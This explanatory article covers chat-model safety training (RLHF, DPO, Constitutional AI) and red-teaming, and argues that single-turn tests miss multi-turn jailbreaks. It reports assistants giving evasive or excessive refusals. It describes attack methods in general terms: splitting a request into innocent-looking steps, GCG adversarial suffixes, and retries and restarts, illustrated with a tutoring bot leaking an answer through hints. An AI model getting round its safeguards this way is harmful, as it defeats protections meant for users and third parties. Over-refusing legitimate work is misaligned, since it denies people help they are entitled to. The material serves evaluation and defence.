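# Red-Teaming and Safety Alignment of Chat Models, and What Single-Turn Testing Misses

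## How chat models are made safe, and what a turn is

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to answer people's messages. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on chat models. A model that can explain chemistry homework can usually also help with harmful requests, so developers add safety alignment, which trains the model to decline those requests while staying useful for legitimate ones. Refusal training is the part of safety alignment that teaches the model which requests to decline and how.

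Safety training is imperfect, and people look for ways round it. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. OpenAI (2025), reporting an exercise in which it and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, associated the term with a malicious actor who wants disallowed content. The broader definition suits testing better, since people can also get a model to break its rules without malice. In red-teaming, developers deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that they can find jailbreaks before other people do and fix the failures.

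Many standard tests evaluate a model's reply to a single message, but users and attackers can continue the conversation. Why this matters depends on how a model produces a reply.

### How a model produces a reply

A chat model carries nothing over from one message to the next, although the conversation looks continuous to the user. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation the programmer's software has to send the earlier messages again along with the new one. Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-turn conversations* gives the same account of the Qwen models. OpenAI can also store the conversation and resend the earlier messages itself, but it still bills the customer for them as input.

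A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The conversation history is all the earlier messages and replies, which the model reads again before each new reply. Write $m_n$ for the user's message in turn $n$, $r_n$ for the reply, and $s$ for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation when it builds a product on the model. Then

$$r_n = f(s, m_1, r_1, \ldots, m_{n-1}, r_{n-1}, m_n)$$

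where $f$ is the model. (It usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same input can produce different replies on different occasions.) In the first turn there is no history and the formula shrinks to $r_1 = f(s, m_1)$. A single-turn test examines the model only there. By the sixth turn the input contains five earlier user messages and five of the model's own replies, and a request that drew a refusal as an opening message may draw help now, because the model is working from a different text. The user wrote only part of that text directly, but influenced the rest by choosing what to ask.

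A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. For long conversations, Google's *Manage application history* advises programmers to send only the relevant part of the history, and Alibaba Cloud suggests cutting or summarizing it. What the model reads therefore depends on the product as well as the model, and a remark in turn 2 that revealed the user's purpose may be missing from the input by turn 40.

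### The hardening cycle

Developers make a chat model harder to misuse by repeating a cycle of five steps: they write a policy on what to refuse, train the model, red-team it, fix the problems the red team finds, and test again. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes who does what at one large developer.

A safeguards team that includes policy specialists, engineers and misuse investigators writes the policy. Outside experts in terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health help stress-test it by looking at how the model responds to difficult prompts. Separate fine-tuning teams then adjust the behaviour of a model that can already write, using methods that range from example answers to automated scoring. The safeguards team discusses with them how the model should and shouldn't behave. For example, Anthropic took advice on self-harm from ThroughLine, a crisis-support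 organization, because it did not want the model to withdraw from every conversation on the subject.

Red-teamers include employees, hired specialists, members of the public who earn bounties for reporting flaws, and increasingly other models. Business Standard reports that Google DeepMind pairs automated tests with manual attacks by specialist teams, and that OpenAI also combines the two. Any red-teamer needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what access they have and how much effort they may put in. Testing against a pupil with a browser and a free evening, for example, gives little reason for confidence that a model would withstand a funded group with its own software and months to spare.

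Developers can fix a safety problem by changing the model itself or by adding protections around it. Anthropic mentions changing the reward models (programs that score replies during training), rewriting system prompts, and adding safeguard classifiers (separate models that screen messages or replies and can block them). Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers concluded that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. The company responded by adding new detection methods and the option of switching the tool off for suspicious accounts.

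The developer then tests the model again. Anthropic's pre-release tests include clear policy violations, ambiguous cases and extended multi-turn conversations. Claude models grade the replies, people check the grades, and the company publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies each new model family. This is the company's own account, and it shows who is responsible for each step but very little about how well they do it. Business Standard notes that much of the industry's testing still happens inside the firms that build the models.

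The steps also depend on one another. The repair team works on the failures the red team finds, and the second test usually resembles the first. If the red team sends only single messages, the developer will repair the model's handling of single messages and then confirm that the repair worked.

### Attack success rate

Someone has to decide whether an attack worked. The judge is the person or model that makes this decision, and for large tests it is nearly always a model. The usual summary of its decisions is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which the judge finds that the attack succeeded. If testers pursue 240 harmful goals and the judge counts 12 successes, then

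$$\text{ASR} = \frac{12}{240} = 5\%$$

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading a safety score as a scientist reads a paper, by asking what the test measured and which claims the result supports. The 5% supports fewer claims than one might think, even ignoring statistical error.

Under this definition, ASR can be counted per attempt or per harmful goal. Suppose the testers tried each of the 240 goals ten times, and 12 goals succeeded once each. The ASR is 5% per goal but 0.5% per attempt (12 in 2,400). Both figures are correct, but readers learn almost nothing from the smaller one if the developer omits its denominator.

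The average may also hide which kinds of goals the attacks succeed on. If 20 of the 240 goals concern fraud and all 12 successes are among them, the ASR is 60% for fraud and zero for everything else. Cisco (2026) found a similar concentration when it tested 15 commercial models, with a few attack techniques and a few kinds of content accounting for much of the single-turn risk.

Judges also make mistakes, marking safe replies as harmful and harmful replies as safe. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic's Claude 4 models scored slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on a standard jailbreak test. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and attributed most of the difference to the automatic grader, which tended to mark a nuanced refusal as a successful attack. Business Standard describes the opposite error, in which a judge passes a harmful reply because it includes a warning.

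An ASR also doesn't measure how a model responds to harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would get the lowest possible ASR. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a public safety ranking, scores models on both harmless and harmful requests. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* likewise asks researchers to count over-refusal, or declining legitimate requests, as a failure alongside harm. Artificial Analysis also tests models with openly downloadable weights without safety classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker would run them that way. The same model might well get a different ASR with a classifier.

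Finally, 12 in 240 could describe 240 single messages or 240 long conversations. Nothing in the number distinguishes them.

### A tutoring bot goes through the cycle

An invented example illustrates the last point. A school wants a bot that helps pupils with their mathematics homework without doing it for them. The school and its supplier write a policy that allows hints but forbids giving away answers, and the supplier trains a model to follow it. Testers then ask the bot outright for the answer to each of 240 homework problems. It gives the answer 12 times, an ASR of 5%. The supplier adds those failures to the training data and repeats the test. This time the bot gives away only two answers, an ASR of under 1%, and the school buys it.

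One pupil has to work out the cost of a theatre trip for 28 children, with tickets at £6 each and a £15 booking fee. The pupil asks for the answer and the bot declines, as it should. The pupil then starts again and, over six messages, asks only for help with the next step. In its first reply, the bot explains that the cost is the tickets plus the fee. In the second, it suggests splitting 28 × 6 into 20 × 6 and 8 × 6. It gives 120 in the third reply and 48 in the fourth, adds them to make 168 in the fifth, and says in the sixth that the £15 still has to be added.

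The bot never wrote the answer, £183. A teacher would probably accept any one of its six replies on its own, because tutors routinely give a stuck pupil a multiplication fact, but a teacher who saw all six would say that the bot had done the homework except for one small addition.

Every step of the cycle contributed to the failure. The policy forbade giving away answers but did not mention that hints may add up to one. The red team asked one question per problem, the supplier repaired the failures the team found, and the second test confirmed the repair. Forbidding the individual hints would replace this failure with another, because a pupil who has done the rest of the work and asks only for 8 × 6 ought to get it.

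A judge who reads each of the tutoring bot's six replies alone finds them all acceptable. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, in its November 2026 recommendations, fails a whole simulated conversation if the model gives an inappropriate reply at any point. That is stricter than grading only the first reply, but it catches the tutoring bot only if the judge reads each reply together with the conversation before it.

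Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) tested something close to this case in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*. They gave tutoring models 240 mathematics problems with their solutions and told them not to reveal the answers. A second model played a student who wanted the answer, and a judge checked for leaks. The mid-sized open model Qwen2.5-32B leaked the answer in 70% of conversations with a student model trained to extract it. These leaks came after almost 11 turns on average, well past the first reply, where a single-turn test stops. OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger model, leaked at a rate of 4.58% (11 conversations, if the run covered the 240 problems once).

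Zhao and colleagues used a simple filter that searched each reply for the digits of the answer and passed only the matches to the judge. In the invented conversation about the theatre trip, the bot never writes 183, so the judge would never have seen any of it. GPT-5 similarly avoided stating the answer in one conversation, but told the student that it was a whole number between 9 and 11. Zhao and colleagues noticed this and decided not to count it, because the tutor had followed its instructions and had not stated the answer. That is a defensible reading of the rule, but it means that 4.58% measures only explicit disclosure. Students could presumably get the answer out of GPT-5 somewhat more often than that.

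In programming exercises, the tutor, an older and smaller model, often began with guidance, moved on to outlines and fragments of code, and then merged them into a complete working program. This counted as a leak because the final reply contained the whole solution.

Requests more serious than homework can take the same form. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on scenarios such as romance scams and identity theft, and found that they gave more help when a request was broken into innocent-looking questions. It also found that the models gave little practical help with complex crime overall, so the increase was from a low level. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

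### From single messages to conversations

What can we infer about conversations from a good score on single messages? The question matters in practice because safety tests inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges this, and says that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Three widely used benchmarks, HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM, rely on single turns, according to Cisco researchers cited in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

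Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responds appropriately to 98.6% of single-turn requests involving clear risk. It tests longer conversations separately because a model's behaviour sometimes changes as the user shares more context. Single-turn and multi-turn results may not rise and fall together, so a buyer may not be able to estimate the multi-turn result by adding a margin to the single-turn score. In Cisco's study, the attack success rate (ASR) for one model rose from 2.74% on single messages to 24.68% in conversations, while for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite it fell from 34.05% to 7.89%.

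## Training a model to refuse harmful requests

A language model trained only to predict text continues a harmful request much as it continues any other. Developers teach it to refuse with the same methods they use for the rest of its behaviour, by showing it good replies, scoring the replies it writes, or giving it pairs of replies with the better one marked. Researchers published most of these methods between 2022 and 2024, and recent work still builds on them. All of these methods can take a whole conversation as input, so whether a model still refuses harmful requests in turn 6 depends heavily on whether its training data include conversations that long.

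### Example replies

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. People write good replies to a set of prompts, and the developer adjusts the model so that those replies become more probable. For refusal training, the set includes harmful requests, each paired with a refusal.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used supervised fine-tuning as the first of three steps in building InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model on about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some written by the contractors. They mainly wanted the model to follow instructions. For potentially harmful requests, they prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. Other developers then applied this training method to refusals.

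Good examples take time to write, and they show the model only what to do. People often find it easier to pick the better of two replies, so developers also collect comparisons.

### Scoring replies with a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns comparisons into a score. In the second step of building InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that reads an input $x$ and a reply $y$ and produces a number $R(x, y)$. They adjusted it so that the following formula predicted the contractors' choices as well as possible:

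$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply that people preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance.

In the third step, the model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each reply, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the supervised model reduced the risk that the model would learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrated.

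Each training episode ended after one reply. The input could include earlier messages (8.4% of the customer prompts were chat), but the training never simulated the user's next message. A reply that was acceptable on its own would therefore lose no reward for making a later harmful request easier to fulfil. The tutoring bot's hints about the theatre trip would all have scored well.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied RLHF to harmlessness as well as helpfulness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected their comparisons in live conversations. At every turn, a crowdworker saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from there. Crowdworkers seeking help chose the more helpful reply, while red-teamers chose the more harmful one. The labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers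 on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is awkward to run, because the developer has to train a reward model and then sample replies throughout the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal that RLHF already has:

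$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In this expression $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Mathematicians can write down the best solution exactly:

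$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible reply, so computing it is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to give the reward instead:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The formula for predicting people's choices uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) follows the same route.) What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

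$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, each with an input $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\theta$ is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is a reply's current probability divided by its probability before this stage of training. Logarithms are natural, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are as before.

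Suppose the pupil from the theatre trip asks the tutoring bot outright for the total cost. The preferred reply $y_w$ is a short refusal, and the rejected reply $y_l$ gives the answer, £183. Before training, the model produces that refusal with probability 0.02 and that answer with probability 0.08. At the start $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. After some training, the refusal has risen to 0.06 and the answer has fallen to 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting,

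$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(0.1 \log \frac{0.06}{0.02} - 0.1 \log \frac{0.02}{0.08}\right) = -\log \sigma(0.248) = -\log 0.562 = 0.577$$

The loss has fallen, as it should. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers the rejected one's. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get more weight. In this example, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.44. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

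A falling loss doesn't guarantee more refusals, because it depends only on the gap between the two ratios. If the refusal's probability had dropped to 0.01 and the answer's to 0.005, the loss would still have improved, to 0.595, but the model would give that refusal half as often as before. The lost probability goes to replies outside the comparison, so the developer has to check what the model now writes. Researchers have also found that refusal training acts mainly on the first words of a reply.

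### A whole conversation as the input

Nothing in the loss requires $x$ to be a single message. It can be the system prompt and the whole conversation so far,

$$x = (s, m_1, r_1, \ldots, m_{n-1}, r_{n-1}, m_n)$$

and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

Two conversations can both end with a pupil asking a chatbot for 8 × 6 but call for different responses. If the pupil has worked out everything else, a teacher would want the bot to say 48. If the bot has supplied every step so far, a teacher would want it to tell the pupil to try this one. A developer can teach both responses by training on the full conversations. If the developer keeps only the last message of each, the two inputs become identical while the preferred responses still differ, so training can at best produce a compromise between them.

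Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regressing the Relative Future* that researchers usually treat all the earlier turns of a conversation as one long input and train the model only on the last reply. Rafailov and colleagues did this with Anthropic's conversations, but they tested dialogue using only the test conversations with a single exchange, so their dialogue scores don't measure how the model performs in later turns.

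Gao and colleagues also criticize the usual approach for taking the earlier replies in its training data from another model, usually an older one. In use, the new model responds to a history containing its own replies, which may look quite different. Statisticians call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift. For example, a model might learn to refuse in turn 4 after three clumsy replies from an older model, then receive the same request after three smooth replies of its own. Training on the model's own conversations addresses this problem but requires simulating a user.

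The training data largely determine whether refusal training covers later turns, but including conversations doesn't entirely remove the single-turn assumption. Standard direct preference optimization (DPO) still evaluates one reply at a time. Suppose a user tries to get harmful information through a series of hints. DPO can train the model to stop at the fourth hint if an annotator has marked stopping as the better reply there, but the method cannot infer without such a label that the first three hints were leading toward harm.

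### Written principles and AI feedback

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and a developer may need new ones when its policy changes. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage method, developed at Anthropic, that replaces many of these comparisons with judgments a model makes by applying written principles.

The first stage produced example replies for training. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts written to provoke harm. The researchers then had it criticize its answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 and rewrite the answer accordingly. They ran four rounds of revision for each prompt and fine-tuned a fresh model on the results. For small models, criticizing the answer first led to less harmful revisions than simply requesting a rewrite, but for large models it made hardly any difference.

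The second stage resembles RLHF. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them according to a principle. Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 of these choices for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and it almost never gave evasive replies. Too much of this training made the model scold users or add the same comforting phrases to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

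Constitutional AI was multi-turn from the start in that its red-team prompts were partial conversations and its feedback model read the conversation before choosing between responses. But its sample instruction for criticism is to look for harm in the model's last response. A model that follows this instruction literally may find nothing wrong with any single hint from the tutoring bot.

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses in training. The document replaces an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The explanations might help in long conversations. A rule against giving answers does not obviously cover giving six hints, but the reason for the rule, that pupils should do their own work, does. Only multi-turn tests could show whether a model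 applies the reason that way.

OpenAI took a related approach with deliberative alignment, which it introduced in December 2024 for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The company trains the model on examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant parts of its safety policy, then uses reinforcement learning with a judge that can see the policy. When deployed, the model relies on what it has learned, without a copy of the policy in its input. The earlier Constitutional AI experiments provide some evidence for the general idea. On 438 test comparisons, about half of them newly written to be more challenging, large models picked the better reply considerably more often when they reasoned step by step first. Reasoning also lets a model review the conversation before it replies, but it will presumably learn to do this only if some of the training examples depend on an earlier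 turn.

### Training on known attacks

In adversarial training, the developer collects jailbreaks that worked, pairs each with the reply the model should have given, and trains the model on the pairs. An attacker then looks for new failures, and the process repeats. MART, an automated version, alternates between improving an attacking model and improving the target model. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews MART and several similar methods, finds that all of them deal only with single-turn dialogue, and proposes a multi-turn method.

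The main danger is overfitting, in which the model learns to recognize the attacks in its training set and little else. For this reason, Li, Han and colleagues excluded any defence tuned against a particular attack when they chose four to test in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The four included one that changes a model's internal activity to make harmful output less likely, and another that applies adversarial training to that internal activity instead of to the text of the prompt. Automated single-message attacks had very low success rates against most of the defences, but all four did far worse against people who could send several messages.

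Adversarial training is still worthwhile despite those failures, because developers should fix the attacks they know about. But the failures mean that the range of attacks in the training set limits what a buyer can infer from a good test result.

### How many turns the training data contain

Researchers have released several of the datasets they use to teach or test refusals, so readers can check how many turns the examples contain.

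| Dataset | One record | Size | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A question and two answers, with labels for harm | 166,800 comparisons | One |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | A conversation that ends in two alternative replies | About 160,000 to 170,000 comparisons | One to five after filtering |
| Anthropic's red-team dialogues | A conversation in which a person tried to provoke harm | 38,961 conversations | Several |
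| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | A successful jailbreak by a person | 537 conversations | 5.4 user messages on average |

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built theirs from 44,600 prompts, most of them machine-generated. They sorted the answers into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, so the dataset distinguishes economic crime from white-collar crime but contains no conversation history at all. (It exists in several versions and subsets, which is why other papers give sizes from about 27,000 comparisons to over 300,000.)

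Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data already contain multi-turn dialogues, but they are short. After removing records with very long messages, Gao and colleagues found that 31.4% of the conversations had one turn, 28.7% had two, 25.0% had three, 12.7% had four and 2.2% had five. The tutoring models that leaked answers to a trained student model did so after almost 11 turns on average, more than twice the length of the longest conversation in this count.

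The later turns seem usable, even though they are short. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic checked how well their reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices at each turn of a conversation. Accuracy was somewhat higher on the first turn and nearly constant after that.

Red-teamers always continued from the worse reply, so the harmful conversations deteriorated as they went on. This worked well for exploring failures, but Bai and colleagues concluded that it was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour, and advised others to continue from the better reply. Nearly all the red-team comparisons (42,000 of 44,000) also came from the project's first and least trained model. A new model trained on them learns from histories in which an assistant has already complied with harmful requests. These histories may not resemble the new model's own conversations much, which is the covariate shift that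 Gao and colleagues describe.

Training on a dataset of conversations doesn't always mean training on whole conversations. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that used Anthropic's data but kept only the last 300 characters of each record, to save memory. That is about 50 words, so any reply of ordinary length would leave no room for the earlier conversation. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) treats the same dataset as a benchmark for single-turn interactions. When a paper reports training a model on a multi-turn dataset, it is worth checking how the researchers processed the records.

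Combining datasets can also separate safety from conversation. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of RLHFlow, a public mix of about 796,000 comparisons. Only 26,874 (3.4%) come from PKU-SafeRLHF, the one component with comparisons made specifically for safety. The mix takes only the helpful half of Anthropic's data, and its two other conversational sets contain general dialogue. A model trained on this mix would learn to hold a conversation from one group of examples and to refuse from another, which contains no conversations. It might still combine the two skills, since models often generalize beyond their training examples, but the data doesn't train it to do so.

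Other researchers have deliberately mixed the two kinds of data. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a safety reward model trained on 113,593 comparisons. Of these, 42,393 (37%) come from the harmful half of Anthropic's data, and the rest are single-turn. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) began training its reward model on the single questions of PKU-SafeRLHF and used Anthropic's red-team dialogues as one of three safety tests. *Suan* (2026), a paper on preference-based safety training, still uses both of these older datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's comparisons, in its experiments.

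All of this concerns public data, and the number of turns in the private datasets behind today's leading commercial models is unknown. Those datasets may include multi-turn conversations, since Anthropic was collecting comparisons in live conversations in 2022. They may still contain few long harmful conversations, because people take longer to produce and label these than single prompts. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues noted that feedback labels often remain private, and that even published ones reveal little about a model's training goals because nobody can absorb tens of thousands of them. Turn counts would be much easier to publish and understand. A buyer can reasonably ask a supplier what share of its refusal examples begin after the first turn, how long the longest ones are, and whether the training software cuts them short.

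### The cost in over-refusal

Refusal training has to reduce harmful replies without increasing over-refusal, and these aims can conflict directly. In Anthropic's early experiments, reward models trained mainly to recognize helpful replies did much worse than chance at picking the harmless one, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data largely solved this for the reward models, especially the larger ones.

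The trained assistant often declined to discuss controversial questions, and after an objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. This kind of over-refusal depends on the conversation history, so the same harmless question might be answered in a new conversation but evaded after a refusal.

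The most direct measurement is the share of legitimate requests that a model declines:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate requests declined}}{\text{legitimate requests tested}}$$

If the tutoring bot refuses 14 of 200 reasonable requests for a hint, its refusal rate on those requests is 7%. The choice of requests matters because few models refuse obviously harmless ones, such as a request to explain photosynthesis. XSTest, a public test that Guo and colleagues used to check their own model, therefore contains harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. Developers can also try to reduce these refusals by including harmless examples in training. Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 harmless prompts along with 600 attack goals in each round.

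The other common approach is to show judges two replies and ask which they prefer, but the instructions can change the result. In Anthropic's first study, crowdworkers chose the more harmless reply, which favoured evasion. For Constitutional AI, Anthropic told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness scores between the helpful-only model and the helpful-and-harmless one then became much smaller, and Bai and colleagues attributed this to the new instructions.

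Comparing two chatbots' responses can also miss over-refusal. Gao and colleagues reproduce a case in which a user asks for pranks to play on a schoolmate, then asks again for a specific one. Both chatbots decline both times. The judge, GPT-4, prefers the chatbot that suggests kind gestures instead, and praises it for refusing. Some people would consider the request harmless and others would worry about bullying, but the comparison cannot show whether refusing was right, because the judge has to choose one of the two refusals.

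XSTest, like a single-turn jailbreak test, examines only a model's first reply, so it would not have detected the early Anthropic assistant getting stuck in refusals after refusing once. A tester could look for that fault by asking the same harmless questions in a new conversation and again after the model has refused something, then comparing the two over-refusal rates.

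## Choosing the attacker a model is tested against

Safety testers always assume some kind of attacker, even if they never describe one. A tester who sends 240 single messages and counts the refusals is assuming an attacker who asks once and gives up. Some users do stop there, but a person who badly wants something from a chatbot will probably try again.

A threat model states the assumptions about the attacker's skill, available time and access to the model, the number of turns, retries and restarts allowed, and whether the attacker reads the replies and acts on them. Each assumption can be narrow or generous.

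### Narrow and generous settings

The main argument for testing against a strong attacker is that a failed attack proves little. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that testers can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it, but if they fail, they may just be less skilled than the real attackers will be. However, tests with stronger attackers cost more, and an unrealistically strong attacker may lead developers to fix weaknesses that nobody would exploit.

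Access matters because some attacks need the model's weights, the numbers inside it. GCG, for example, uses them to search for a string of characters that makes a harmful reply more likely when added to a request. Anyone can run GCG on a model with downloadable weights, so a test of such a model should allow it. If people can reach a model only through a chat window, it is reasonable to test it that way. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that testers may still need more access than attackers have, such as a version without safety training, to be confident of finding what attackers could find. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body, recommends testing the whole system as well as the model, since the safeguards around a model change how the system behaves.

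Limiting a test to one turn lets testers see exactly which message caused a failure. But anyone can continue a conversation with a public chatbot, so attackers don't face this limit. Even a five-turn test would probably have missed many of the tutoring models' leaks.

An attacker can retry a message, perhaps reworded, from the same point in the conversation, or restart in a new conversation that doesn't contain the model's earlier refusal. Because replies vary, even an identical message may succeed the second time. Allowing one attempt per goal is a fair way to model a casual user. For a determined user, the right limit on attempts depends on how quickly the provider suspends accounts and how easily people can open new ones.

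More time lets attackers improve their methods. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave it better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The test measured hacking ability rather than refusals, but a hurried red team could underestimate the risk of jailbreaks in the same way.

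Testers can also measure effort in money. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which the safety nonprofit FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one for either model would cost more than $14,200. A buyer can compare these costs with what an attacker might plausibly spend, which is hard to do with a percentage.

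Skill made a large difference in the same study. A program that assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, while 500 expert-guided attacks produced 385. Most users are novices, which is a reason to test with novices, but a novice can copy an expert's published attack. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 to grade jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to deploy.

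The last choice is between a fixed script and an adaptive attacker. With a fixed script, every model gets the same messages, so the results are easy to compare. An adaptive attacker behaves more like a real person and can exploit whatever a particular model's replies reveal.

### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to make automated attacks comparable. They found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. One neglected detail, the length at which testers cut off the model's reply, could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%.

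HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, which serve as goals for an attacker. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background text and 110 come with an image. Developers may tune their attacks and defences on 100 of the behaviours, and the other 410 are for the final test.

In the test, an attack method first turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. The target model then answers each prompt, always choosing the most likely next piece of text so that the result is repeatable. Finally, a classifier decides whether the reply exhibits the behaviour. For most behaviours, the classifier is a version of Meta's open model Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained for this task. The ASR for a behaviour is the share of its prompts that succeed.

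A clear attempt at the behaviour counts as a success even if the content is wrong, so that an incompetent model doesn't pass for a safe one. No prompt comes with a conversation history, and even the 100 behaviours that have background text include that text with the request.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Some methods used the model's internals, some only its replies, and some reused prompts developed on another model. Every model was vulnerable to at least one method, but none of the methods worked against all 33.

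In their own adversarial training experiment, they trained a model against GCG. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the small version of Llama 2. The training helped less against attacks that did not resemble GCG, and both small versions of Llama 2 did better on average across many attacks. A test that used only GCG would have ranked the new model first.

Testers can also try to elicit HarmBench's behaviours over several turns. Li and colleagues' human testers did this for 240 of the behaviours, with an ASR above 70%. In May 2026, Cisco still described HarmBench's own procedure as exclusively single-turn.

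### AILuminate and TrustLLM

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit with industry and academic members. Version 1.0 (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) has 24,000 English prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. Half form a practice set for developers, and the other half a confidential set for official grades. The prompts represent one user who asks for harmful content directly and another who knows a little about AI safety and might, for instance, claim to be a researcher. Neither is an expert who adapts to the replies. The paper states that such an expert would achieve a "substantially higher unsafe rate".

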